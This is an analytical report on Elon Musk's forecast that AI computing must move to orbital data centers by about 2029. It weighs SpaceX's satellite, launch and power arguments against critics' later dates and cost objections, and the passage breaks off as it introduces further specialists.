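# Elon Musk's forecast that AI computing must move to space by about 2029

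## What Musk said about 2029

On August 14, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on the social network X, "Orbital compute will be the only way to scale AI," and put the date at "probably sometime in 2029". Orbital compute is processing capacity in space, used to train and run AI models. Musk gave two reasons, "power availability & permitting problems on land". He heads SpaceX, a rocket and AI company that sells computing on land and plans to sell it from orbit.

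Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026) quotes the sentence in full and sensibly reads it as a claim about where the next large block of computing can go. Musk did not predict that data centers on Earth would shut down. He didn't mention cost, and his "probably" softens the date more than the claim. Benzinga also found it striking that the bank JPMorgan modeled SpaceX as building on land until 2029 and then turning to orbit for further growth. The matching date is weaker evidence than it looks, because JPMorgan was modeling one company that owns rockets, while Musk was talking about AI as a whole.

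Musk does not seem to have called 2029 the most important year for AI. The claim comes from the headline of Jin (2026), *Маск назвал 2029 год важнейшим для ИИ* ("Musk named 2029 the most important year for AI"), which covered the post a day later for the Russian technology site iXBT. The article itself reports the same two reasons, power and permits, but attributes no remark about the year's importance to Musk. No such statement by him has turned up in English either, so the phrase is almost certainly a headline writer's interpretation.

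### Orbital data centers and gigawatts

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries AI chips and runs them on solar power. Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, presented the company's first design, AI1, in a promotional video in June 2026, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). Radiators, panels that give off heat as infrared light, cool the chips. Lasers send the results to Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, which relays them to Earth. The planned orbit is sun-synchronous, ideally one that follows the line between day and night, so that a satellite is in sunlight almost all the time.

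SpaceX's product page, *STARMIND*, describes a satellite 20 meters tall and 70 meters across, with 120 kilowatts of computing on average and 150 at peak. SpaceX later raised the computing figures to 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, according to *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026). These higher figures are for a modified Nvidia system that fills one rack on the ground, so each satellite does roughly the work of one data center rack.

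Computing capacity is measured here in electric power, because chips vary widely in speed but all use electricity, which Musk expects to run short. A gigawatt of compute is AI hardware that draws a billion watts, or about 8,000 racks of 120 kilowatts each. SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites, which would draw a total of 120 gigawatts at the original 120 kilowatts each.

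Musk's gigawatt figures for land and orbit are not directly comparable. In Patel's February 2026 podcast interview, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, Musk estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly a gigawatt of generating capacity. That figure includes the networking and storage around the chips, an extra 40% for cooling on the hottest days, and another 20 to 25% to cover generators that are out for servicing. Compounded, the last two allowances add about 70%. A gigawatt of generating capacity on land therefore supports much less than a gigawatt of chips, whereas SpaceX's satellite figures count only the computing load.

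It also matters whether a forecast is about annual additions, the compute that companies switch on in one year, or the installed total, which is everything in operation. Patel put the world's installed total in February 2026 at perhaps 20 to 25 gigawatts. Musk said on an October 20 earnings call that SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts on land in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). One company would then be adding, in one year, close to half of Patel's total for the whole world.

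Orbit could add more AI computing capacity each year than land and still have less in total for a long time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that land starts with 100 gigawatts and adds 30 a year, while orbit starts with none and adds 40. Orbit would take ten years to match land's total.

### The dated forecasts

Musk was giving dates well before August. Tom's Hardware reported one he gave at a U.S.-Saudi investment forum in November 2025. He gave the next in January 2026 at Davos, the yearly meeting of the World Economic Forum, where he spoke with Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock. Business Today's *The lowest-cost place to run AI data centres will be in space* (2026) reports those remarks.

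On February 2, 2026, Musk announced in a memo that SpaceX had bought xAI, his AI company. SatNews' *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity’s Future* (2026) gives that date, and Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, wrote on Tuesday, February 3 that Musk had posted the memo on Monday. Some accounts wrongly date it to October 2025. The interview with Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, followed on February 5.

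From the summer on, Musk talked more about the satellites themselves. *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) recounts a July appearance on Sean Hannity's television show, and Ehsan quotes a post of August 24. IT之家's *全球首富马斯克预言：2029年太空AI算力将远超地面算力* (2026) paraphrases an October 31 post on X in Chinese, so its exact wording is less reliable than that of August 14. The newest forecast is from an investment conference on November 7, and its dates come from the headline of Liang (2026), *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers*.

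| When and where | What Musk forecast | When that falls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, U.S.-Saudi forum | Orbit is the cheapest place for AI in four or five years | Late 2029 to late 2030 | Tom's Hardware |
| January 2026, Davos | Orbit is the cheapest place within two to three years | Early 2028 to early 2029 | Business Today |
| February 2, merger memo | Orbit is the cheapest place within two to three years; "in the long term" it is the only way to scale | Early 2028 to early 2029; no date for the second part | Condon and O'Brien |
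| February 5, interview | Orbit is the cheapest place in 30 to 36 months; in five years, each year's launches exceed all AI on Earth | August 2028 to February 2029; early 2031 | Patel |
| July, television | First AI satellite within the next year, large-scale deployment by 2028 | 2027; 2028 | Giella |
| August 14, post | Orbit is the only way to scale AI | "Probably sometime in 2029" | Benzinga |
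| August 24, post | First launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "significant scale" the year after | Late 2027; 2028 | Ehsan |
| October 31, post | Monthly additions in orbit pass those on land, then far exceed them | 2028; 2029 | IT之家 |
| November 7, conference | First launch in the third quarter of 2027, "massive scale" by 2029 | Mid-2027; 2029 | Liang |

### Four claims that are easy to run together

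Leaving aside the launch dates, Musk is making four different claims here:

- Orbit is the cheapest place to run AI.
- Orbit is the only way to keep adding compute.
- Orbit adds more compute each month than land does.
- Orbit outgrows everything on Earth.

Orbit could become the cheapest place without any of the rest coming true. Imagine that in 2029 a satellite really does deliver computing for less than a building in Texas, but that Starship, the large reusable rocket on which SpaceX's plans depend, flies only a few dozen times a year. SpaceX would sell every satellite it could launch. Most new chips would still go into buildings, because orbit would have no room for them. (Orbit is not the cheapest place today: SemiAnalysis puts the present cost at several times that of computing on land.)

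The August 14 post is about quantity, so it could be true even if computing in orbit stayed expensive. Patel opened the February interview by objecting that energy is only 10 to 15% of the cost of owning a data center, so free sunlight saves little. Musk answered that the problem is the availability of energy, because chip output grows roughly exponentially while electricity output outside China is close to flat. If that is right, a company with chips but no electricity to run them might pay a large premium for orbit.

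But a shortage of power and permits on land would not by itself move AI computing to space. If that shortage comes in 2029 and the rockets are not ready, orbit may be the only way to grow and still add almost no capacity, so AI computing would stall. The two reasons in Musk's post address only the need for orbit, not whether the rockets will be ready.

If "only" is taken literally, the claim requires growth on land to stop almost everywhere. Musk told Patel that China's electrical output is rising rapidly, so by his own account there is a very large exception. A looser reading is that capacity on land will keep growing, but too slowly to absorb all the new chips. That is much easier to believe, and it is compatible with most of the new chips still going on land.

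Orbit could add more computing capacity each month than land even if it were no cheaper and land still had room, because buyers might choose satellites to get capacity sooner. The difficulty is the number of satellites needed. To match the 10 gigawatts that Musk said SpaceX could add on land in 2027, the company would have to launch about 57,000 AI1 satellites in a year, at 175 kilowatts each. About 19,000 satellites are in orbit now, according to Giella. The October 31 forecast also compares what orbit adds with what all companies add on land, not only SpaceX.

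In the interview, Musk predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI each year than the cumulative total on the ground. This is the stronger of two versions of the claim about outgrowing Earth. If it came true, orbit would also be adding more AI each month than land, because land's total includes whatever it adds in a year. Orbit would not necessarily be cheaper, and land could still be growing.

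The weaker version is only that total capacity in orbit exceeds total capacity on land. Orbit would have to add capacity faster than land for a while to get there, but it could then add less than land and still keep its lead, for instance if an accident halted launches for a year.

News coverage tends to blur new capacity and total capacity. IT之家's headline means that AI compute in space will far exceed compute on the ground in 2029. Most readers would take that to mean total compute, but the article describes new capacity per month. A few days later, 凤凰网's *马斯克预言AI算力将全部搬上太空* (2026) reported that new capacity in space would overtake new capacity on the ground between the end of 2028 and 2029. It also reported, without giving a year, that Musk expects all AI compute to move to space eventually.

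### Whether the date has moved

Musk has changed his forecast of when orbit will become the cheapest place for AI computing once, to an earlier date. In November 2025 he said four or five years, which meant late 2029 at the earliest. In January 2026 he said two to three years, and his forecasts from that month and February all end in early 2029. He has said nothing since that clearly pushes that date back.

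Over 2026, the claim Musk attached to the date changed more than the date itself. In the February memo, orbit was the only way to scale "in the long term". By August, he was saying it would be the only way by 2029. This is a much bolder forecast than the one about cost, but it is easier to check because it names a calendar year. With a forecast of "two to three years", the deadline moves back each time the forecast is repeated.

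The satellite schedule is harder to judge. Between August and November, the planned first launch moved up from late 2027 to the third quarter of that year, while the year for large deployment went from 2028 to 2029. That could be a one-year delay, or it could equally be a single plan for "significant" deployment in 2028 and "massive" deployment in 2029, since neither target came with a number. Musk has given gigawatt figures, but not for those years. In the interview he gave a few hundred gigawatts a year by early 2031, and the memo that GovCon Wire reported gives 100 gigawatts a year from a million tons of satellites, with no date.

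SpaceX was more guarded in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing, dated May 20, 2026, projected deployment "as early as 2028". Ehsan sees a gap of at least a year between this and Musk's August 24 post. That seems too harsh, because the last quarter of 2027 comes just before 2028, and one test satellite is not a deployment. SpaceX's more telling warning to investors was that the timeline for 100 gigawatts in orbit "may be difficult or impossible to determine", as quoted by R&D World.

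Traders on the prediction market Kalshi were betting on a far smaller amount of computing in orbit. At the time of the August 14 post, according to Benzinga, they gave a 15% chance that a one-megawatt orbital data center would be running before January 2029, and a 39% chance before 2035. One megawatt is about the power of six AI1 satellites.

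## The case for moving AI computing to orbit by 2029

Musk gave two reasons in the August 14 post. The rest of his argument is spread across interviews, earnings calls and SpaceX's share filings. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, contains the fullest written version. The argument has six premises, and the year 2029 depends on four of them.

| Premise | Does the date 2029 depend on it? |
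|---|---|
| Demand for AI chips keeps growing fast | Yes. Slower growth would postpone the shortage |
| Power plants, grid connections and permits on land grow slowly | Yes. This sets the year in which land runs short |
| Sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit is nearly constant and needs no grid or batteries | No. It is as true now as it will be in 2035 |
| Radiators can get rid of the waste heat | No, although their weight affects how much computing each rocket can carry |
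| Reusable rockets make launch cheap | Yes. Starship has to be flying cheaply and very often by then |
| Factories can mass-produce AI satellites, as SpaceX does with Starlink | Yes. They have about two years after the first launch to reach volume |

### The shortage on land

On the August 4 earnings call, Musk told analysts that demand was growing by 200% a year, "maybe higher", according to SpaceX's (2026) transcript. At that rate, demand would at least triple every year. In the June filing, SpaceX compared the growth of data centers with that of US electricity generation, which rose by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. China's generation rose about twice as fast in those last two years.

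The gap between these rates is the strongest part of Musk's case, because it means the date barely depends on how much spare power is left on land. If AI capacity tripled every year, finding twice as much power as expected would delay the shortage by less than eight months. SpaceX is growing at a similar pace. It had 0.4 gigawatts of compute in mid-2025 and 1.4 gigawatts a year later. It expects a little over 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and Musk's guess for the end of 2027 is closer to 10 than to 5. Two more years of fivefold annual growth from 10 gigawatts would take the company to 250, and it is hard to see any grid supplying that.

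But demand for chips adds to electricity use only if the chips are made. In the same answer about demand, Musk said that the current limiting factor was memory chips, whose output rises by around 20% a year. At that rate, the world would make only about 1.7 times as much memory in 2029 as in 2026, and power companies might well keep up. AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for memory, so AI hardware can grow faster than total memory output, but it can't triple every year for long that way. Musk's date therefore depends on a boom in chip production as well as a shortage of power.

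SpaceX plans to address the chip problem through Terafab, a chipmaking project with Tesla and Intel. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing hardware a year. As of June, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no timeline, milestones or budget for any particular plant.

SpaceX's own building record weakens the claim that building on land is slow. The company switched on the first cluster at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, in 122 days, and the first at Colossus II in 91. It puts the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site at about two years. Musk told analysts in August that the tentative target was 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but that close to 15 was more likely. In *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, Sataua (2026) noted that Musk concentrated on land during that call,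 although SpaceX had also discussed data centers in space. Defenders of the 2029 date could reply that SpaceX has taken the easy sites first (the original Colossus was built inside an old factory) and that permits will get harder to obtain with each new project. That may be right, but it is a prediction about 2028 and 2029, and SpaceX's results so far suggest the opposite.

### Sunlight, heat, rockets and factories

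SpaceX estimates that panels in a dawn-dusk orbit collect more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on land, which is about right. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter around the clock. A good desert site gets about 1 kilowatt per square meter at noon, but averages only about 0.25 because of night, low sun and clouds. The orbital panels therefore receive about 5.4 times as much sunlight.

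Getting power sooner is a bigger advantage of orbit than the fivefold saving in panel area, which would not by itself justify a rocket because panels and desert land are fairly cheap. A new data center on land has to wait for a firm, connected supply of electricity, a delay known as time to power. A satellite has its full supply as soon as it unfolds its panels, without negotiating with a utility or facing objections from neighbors. SpaceX argues that this would let it put the newest chips to work before competitors who are still waiting for a connection. Chips lose value quickly, so starting sooner could be worth a lot even if orbit cost somewhat more.

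Heat is a simpler matter in principle. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so radiators have to do all the cooling. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that Musk dismissed the "bizarre debate about radiators in space" at a Terafab event in March and pointed to the 10,000 satellites SpaceX had in orbit. Musk is right that radiators work, but Starlink is weaker evidence than it sounds because an internet satellite gives off far less heat than a rack of AI chips. The dispute is over how heavy the radiators need to be.

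The date depends far more on rockets. With Starship, SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. The first Falcon 9 had already cut it to about $2,700 in 2010. Musk's own argument about cost depends on a further drop. AI in space makes "extremely compelling sense", he said in a remark that Griessel quotes, "as soon as the cost to orbit drops to a low number". His argument can't support a particular year until someone can say when the cost will drop.

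SpaceX's strongest argument is about manufacturing. It builds and launches its own Starlink satellites and connects them by laser, and roughly 10,200 were working in orbit on June 30. No other company has comparable experience. In the June filing, SpaceX called AI satellites an evolution of Starlink and said it had already solved the hardest part. It expects to become the first company to build satellites "at the scale of automotive manufacturing", and it plans to make the AI satellites at a new factory in Bastrop, Texas. But SpaceX took about seven years from its first Starlink launch in 2019 to reach 10,200 working satellites, and it has to get far more AI satellites working in much less time.

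### A million tons a year

The calculation behind the plan's scale appears in both Musk's February merger memo and the June filing. If SpaceX launched a million metric tons of satellites a year, and each ton carried 100 kilowatts of computing, it would add 100 gigawatts of compute every year.

The same figures give a target for the satellite designers. A metric ton is 1,000 kilograms, so 100 kilowatts per ton means 10 kilograms for each kilowatt delivered to the chips. Engineers call this ratio mass per kilowatt and write it as kg/kW. The 10 kilograms have to cover the entire satellite, including the solar panels, radiators, lasers, fuel and frame as well as the chips. An AI1 satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing could weigh no more than 1.2 tons. (SpaceX wrote "over 100 kilowatts" per ton, so its target is slightly stricter still.)

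The number of flights needed depends on Starship's payload. The current version, V3, is supposed to carry 100 tons when fully reusable, and SpaceX wants later versions to carry twice as much.

| New compute in orbit each year | Satellites at 175 kW | Mass at 10 kg/kW | Starship flights at 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 5,700 | 10,000 tons | 100 |
| 10 GW | 57,000 | 100,000 tons | 1,000 |
| 100 GW | 571,000 | 1,000,000 tons | 10,000 |

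Ten thousand flights a year is about 27 a day. The larger Starship would cut that to 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. In its June filing, SpaceX refers to "thousands of launches per year".

These figures far exceed what SpaceX launches now. Musk told analysts in August that its Falcon rockets carry roughly 2,500 tons to orbit each year. A million tons would be 400 times as much. By March 2026, the company had launched about 7,400 tons in total. If all of that had been AI satellites at 10 kg/kW, they would have provided 0.74 gigawatts, less than the two Colossus sites in Memphis and nearby Mississippi did at the time.

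The forecast for 2029 does not require 100 gigawatts a year, so a fairer comparison uses the flight rate Musk expects. In August he thought that Starship would probably be flying at least once a day within a year. If it flew once a day, with a full load of AI satellites each time, orbit would gain about 3.7 gigawatts a year, little more than a third of the 10 gigawatts that Musk thinks SpaceX could add on land in 2027. For orbit to become the main place where AI computing grows, Starship would have to fly several times a day, or building on land would have to slow drastically.

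Faster growth in demand doesn't strengthen the case for orbit, because if AI capacity tripled every year, it would exceed both what power plants could supply and what Starship could launch. The estimates also depend heavily on satellite weight, since doubling it to 20 kg/kW would halve the computing each flight delivers.

### What SpaceX has committed to

SpaceX's February merger with xAI brought the rockets, satellites and AI data centers into one company. The merger was a real commitment, but it doesn't show that anyone else believed in the plan, because Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX accounted for the deal as one between entities under common control.

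SpaceX calls the orbital project Starmind. Hively (2026) reported in August, in *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, that Nvidia is supplying the chips. On the August call, Musk described the satellite as essentially an optimized version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's rack-sized AI computer. At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, finance chief Bret Johnsen repeated the 2027 date for the first launches, according to Griessel.

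Musk also wants to install the same computer in data centers on Earth, because he expects it to be simpler and cheaper than the standard rack. This is sensible engineering, and it protects SpaceX if Starship is late, because computers designed for orbit could be used on the ground instead. SpaceX's decision to build only on Nvidia hardware therefore commits it much more firmly to AI than to space.

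SpaceX is putting most of its investment into AI infrastructure, which for now means data centers on land. Of the $18.4 billion it invested in the second quarter, about $15.8 billion went to AI compute, and the rest went to Starship, launch sites, satellites and ground stations. Johnsen told analysts in August that new investment in compute was paying for itself in less than a year. As long as that continues, SpaceX has good reason to keep building on land wherever it can get power, and a decision to shift its spending to orbit would be much better evidence of a power shortage than any forecast. On the October 20 call, Johnsen said that capital spending would rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

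On the same call, Musk said that SpaceX's annual recurring revenue at the end of 2027 would most likely be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The forecast seemed to startle Johnsen, according to 东方财富网's *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026). In August, Musk had promised $100 billion for December 2026, so the range runs from no growth to tenfold growth. If Musk is that unsure about his own company's revenue 14 months ahead, he probably can't predict to within a year when a worldwide power shortage will happen.

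### What SpaceX told investors

At Davos in January, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer". Three months later, SpaceX warned prospective investors in a confidential draft of its share prospectus that its orbital data centers might never be commercially viable. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) first reported the warning, and The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted it with Musk's remark.

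Such warnings deserve somewhat less weight because US securities law requires companies to list their risks, and a long list protects them from lawsuits, as Reuters explains. SpaceX's lawyers would have written something similar about almost any new product. By June, the wording also included "technologies that do not exist", but that sentence covers a lunar economy and human augmentation as well as orbital computing, so it isn't clear which of them the phrase refers to.

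Two other passages in the June filing are harder to dismiss. In its summary of risks, SpaceX first lists the possibility that Starship might arrive late or fly too seldom, which it expects would delay orbital AI among other projects. The second passage is the warning about the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year, a goal SpaceX would not have needed to name if it were only being generally cautious.

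In the filing, SpaceX told investors that solar energy in orbit was "the only truly scalable solution" to the energy limits on Earth, which is close to what Musk wrote in August. Unlike Musk, it set no deadline. The only date it gave for orbital compute was 2028, for the start of deployment.

### Outside support and SpaceX's interest

JPMorgan's model is the best-known outside support for the 2029 date. According to Benzinga, the bank expects SpaceX to have roughly 9 gigawatts on land that year, before it turns to orbit. But SpaceX plans to add 10 gigawatts on land in 2027. If it does, it will pass JPMorgan's 2029 figure about two years early. That would mean building on land is much easier than the bank assumed, which weakens the reason for moving to orbit. If SpaceX falls far short of its plan, Musk's forecasts deserve less trust.

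JPMorgan also helped to sell SpaceX's shares. The cover of the June prospectus lists J.P. Morgan among the joint book-running managers, the banks that market a share sale and collect the orders. These banks earn fees from the company and usually hope for more business from it. US rules separate a bank's analysts from its dealmakers, and nothing suggests that JPMorgan changed its model to please a client. Still, the bank is not a neutral source, and few analysts who cover SpaceX are. Seven of the eight analysts who asked questions on the August call worked for banks named on the prospectus cover.

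Patrick Bowen, the head of the chip startup Neurophos, told Benzinga that he saw "no single engineering obstacle that can't be overcome". His company is developing chips that compute with light and should use less power. They would then produce less heat, so satellites could have smaller radiators and weigh less. But Bowen has a product to sell, and such chips would also strengthen the case for keeping AI computing on land, because they would ease the electricity shortage that is supposed to drive it into space.

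SpaceX has more at stake than any of these supporters. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That was nearly three times the previous quarter's AI revenue and well above the $5.25 billion from Starlink and related services. Net income was $4.4 billion. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the shares rose more than 8% in late trading after the results.

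Much of this money comes from renting out computers on the ground. Anthropic alone agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can now leave at 90 days' notice. A shortage of computing capacity on land would raise the rents SpaceX charges for its existing data centers and create the market for its satellites. The forecast also helps SpaceX raise money, because lenders will be more willing to finance its spending if they believe AI can only keep growing in orbit. Gerut cites analysts' estimates that SpaceX's capital spending will reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029.

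## The case for a later date or for staying on the ground

Musk's critics mostly dispute the date, the cost or the kinds of work that satellites could do. Very few say that computing in orbit is impossible, and several expect it to matter eventually. Jeff Bezos, researchers at Forethought and engineers at Google expect large-scale orbital computing in the 2030s or later. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks orbit will suit some jobs early, but general AI computing only if demanding conditions are met. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank want to keep building on the ground for the foreseeable future.

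### In the 2030s or later

Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world. In a May paper for the group, *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) concluded that orbit probably won't hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. They suggest 10% of new capacity as a rough threshold for "meaningful". But they find it credible that space could take much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s.

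Parrack and Moorhouse are much closer to Musk on cost. If Starship's development stays on track, they expect orbital data centers to compete with today's data centers on land within three to five years, between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Musk's forecasts of when orbit will be cheapest end in early 2029, so the gap could be only a few months. They disagree with him more about electricity. They don't think power on land is a fundamental limit, because manufacturers can build more gas turbines and companies can pay more to do without the grid by combining gas, solar panels and batteries. If they are right, companies could still scale AI on land even in a year when orbit was cheapest.

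The dates in Parrack and finm's *Will we really put data centers in space?* (2026) depend on a single rocket, Starship. Parrack and finm put its competitors years behind. Forethought, introducing a podcast with Parrack, said the whole case depends on launch costs of about $100 per kilogram or less. The study also includes a warning that chip production may be a tighter limit than launches by the time Starship is ready. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, Parrack called chips and memory probably the "most biting constraint of all". Such a shortage, like the memory shortage Musk described in August, would leave fewer chips to power, so the electricity available on land would be enough for longer.

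Another commenter there, David T, praised the study but thought it favored orbit too much. Its fastest scenario has Starship reaching 10,000 launches by 2028. Because SpaceX already launches exceptionally often, David T doubted it could multiply its rate by 50 in two years with an experimental rocket. The objection is persuasive, but it doesn't affect the main forecast, because Parrack and Moorhouse don't need the fastest scenario to conclude that little will happen before 2030.

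A more serious limitation is that Forethought assumes no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forethought guesses that with such AI, the move to orbit might come sooner. It might also come later, because an economy growing very fast could use up Earth's oil and gas first. Musk expects demand for AI to at least triple every year, which is hard to imagine continuing for long without roughly this kind of AI. So Forethought's dates apply to a world that changes more slowly than the one in Musk's forecast.

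Google's date comes from Project Suncatcher, its plan to fly its own AI chips on solar-powered satellites. Google's engineers calculated that about 10,000 satellites would match a one-gigawatt data center on the ground, and that launch would have to cost about $200 per kilogram for the plan to make financial sense, 凤凰网 reports. In their 2025 paper on the project, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues projected that launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s. SpaceX's target for Starship is $185 or less, so Google and Musk nearly agree on the price but differ by several years on when launches will reach it. Part of that gap may be real, because Google was projecting the price that customers pay for a launch, whereas SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost.

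Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, is more cautious still. According to 凤凰网, he thinks orbital data centers will take about 20 years to become cheaper than those on the ground. His words at a technology conference in Turin in October 2025 were "in the next couple of decades", which could mean sooner. Blue Origin has since applied to launch 51,600 satellites, as Forethought notes. Bezos has an obvious reason to play down a rival's schedule, and Amazon earns a great deal from data centers on land. But he also has a rocket company to promote, and if that were his only aim, he would have named a much earlier date.

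Two consulting firms have published similar estimates. Bain & Company expects that orbital data centers could begin to scale in the early 2030s. BCG thinks satellites could capture 10% to 15% of the global AI data center market by 2040, which would leave at least 85% on the ground eleven years after Musk's date. It advises business leaders not to "overcorrect" their plans on land. BCG counts only the uses for which orbit has some advantage, and Turyshev has studied the number of such uses more closely than anyone else.

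### Early for some jobs, conditional for the rest

In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) divides orbital computing into three regimes by where the data come from and who uses the results: processing data from space, computing inside communication networks, and serving users on Earth. He applies the same tests of weight, communications and working life to all three, but the regimes differ in how much they benefit from being in orbit.

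The strongest early use for computers in orbit is processing data collected in space. An imaging satellite collects far more data than it can easily send down, and a computer on board can reduce the load by discarding cloudy pictures or picking out the region that matters. The computer can also steer the spacecraft or handle a fault before the next contact with Earth. Operators would judge it by what it adds to the mission, so it can be worth launching at prices that would be far too high for running a chatbot.

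Next is computing inside communication networks, where the chips ride on satellites that already relay data for paying customers and share their frame, pointing system, laser links and ground stations. The chips might route traffic, store popular files close to users or watch for attacks on the network. The advantage of sharing disappears if the extra computing requires more antennas or ground stations.

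Serving users on Earth gets neither kind of help. Turyshev finds that it could work only if the satellites meet five conditions at once: they must be light, exchange little data with the ground for the energy they use, keep their chips busy, last for years, and cost very little to build and launch (at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for a typical design). He calls this conclusion "conditional and narrow". He considers orbit suitable for jobs that need a lot of calculation and little data, and can wait, such as large simulations, film rendering, or long training runs with the data loaded in advance. Interactive services that depend on users or storage on Earth are poor candidates.

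Musk's plan falls in this hardest regime because SpaceX's customers are on Earth. SpaceX can reasonably expect some of the benefit of a shared network, since Starlink already has the lasers, ground stations and staff. But each AI satellite still needs its own solar panels and radiators. Turyshev estimates a total of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt delivered to the chips, roughly three to six times SpaceX's target of 10.

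Turyshev also calculates how many satellites it would take to relieve the grid. US forecasts have the average load of data centers growing by 17 to 46 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028. Absorbing all of that growth in orbit would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares. Like Musk, and unlike Forethought, Turyshev accepts that the real bottleneck on land is often the delivery of power, because grid connections are slow and equipment is scarce, but he doubts that moving to orbit is the remedy.

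Turyshev sets no date, and a very cheap Starship would do much to meet his cost condition. His list of suitable jobs may also leave out some AI work. A text chatbot sends only a few kilobytes per answer, which is very little data for the electricity it uses, so it could pass his data test even if the delay annoyed some users.

Forethought and Turyshev reach nearly opposite conclusions about which AI work would move to space first. Forethought's Parrack and Moorhouse expect early orbital data centers to run finished models (inference), because the links between satellites are too slow for training new ones. Turyshev favors training runs over interactive services because he is more worried about the link to the ground. If both restrictions hold, the early data centers would mostly do inference that can wait, such as processing a large archive of documents overnight. David T suggested another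 market, military computing close to where it is needed, whose buyers care much less about price.

### On the ground for the foreseeable future

Altman made his best-known remark on the subject in February, when he told the Indian Express that putting data centers in space "with the current landscape" was "ridiculous", according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. In the longer, milder quotation in Briefly's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk's idea of putting data centers in space*, he said that the idea could make sense someday, but that launch costs and the difficulty of repairing a chip in space were still in the way. He concluded that orbital data centers were "not something that's going to matter at scale this decade".

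So Altman rejects the date and the present cost but accepts that orbital computing is feasible. His forecast rules out 2029 but not 2031, so he is much closer to Forethought than the word "ridiculous" suggests. His point about repairs is sound but probably not decisive. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that about 9% of the chips in orbit would fail each year with nobody to replace them, and that an operator would have to buy about 40% more launches and supporting hardware over a data center's life to compensate.

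The argument resumed in July, shortly after SpaceX sold shares to the public. On July 11, Altman wrote to Musk on X, "homeboy you're the one selling public market investors on short-term space datacenters," as quoted in Webull's *Sam Altman Just Criticized SpaceX's Data Centers in Space*. Musk's reply began, "We start flying them". A first flight would not answer Altman's objection, which was about the short term and about scale.

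By then the two men were trading insults. The Nightly (2026) reports that Musk accused Altman of stealing a charity (OpenAI, which they had co-founded) and that a US court had dismissed Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over his departure from it. OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business and relies on data centers on land, so Altman has a clear interest in the answer. But he had also considered buying Stoke Space, a rocket company, to put data centers in orbit, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026), so he presumably takes the long-term idea seriously.

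Son's main objection is cost. At the annual meeting of SoftBank's mobile unit on June 23, he said that building data centers in space had little merit and that computing on Earth would decide the AI race, The Edge Singapore reports. He puts electricity at only about 7% of the cost of AI infrastructure, with most of the money going to chips and other hardware (TechNews, *孫正義批馬斯克太空資料中心毫無意義*, 2026). Free sunlight could therefore save about 7% at most, and Son expected launches, maintenance and communication delays to cancel out that saving (Stanciuc, *Masayoshi Son dismisses Musk’s space data centres as an AI-race bet*, 2026). He added that "the next few years will be far more important" than what might happen in a decade or so, which implies that he thinks orbital computing is about ten years away.

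Patel raised much the same objection in the February interview. In both cases, it counts against the claim that orbit will be cheapest but does little to rebut the August 14 post. To rebut that post, Son would have to show that land can supply enough power.

SoftBank is betting on data centers on the ground. It made an initial commitment of $19 billion to Stargate, a project to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, Fortune notes, and orbital data centers would compete with what it is building. SoftBank is also considering an investment in Tokyo Electric Power, Japan's largest utility, according to *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire* (Seo, 2026). That plan is somewhat at odds with Son's argument, because an investor who thought electricity was a minor matter would have less reason to buy into a power company.

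The specialists Fortune interviewed in February have less money at stake. Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, quotes four of them, and their objections differ.

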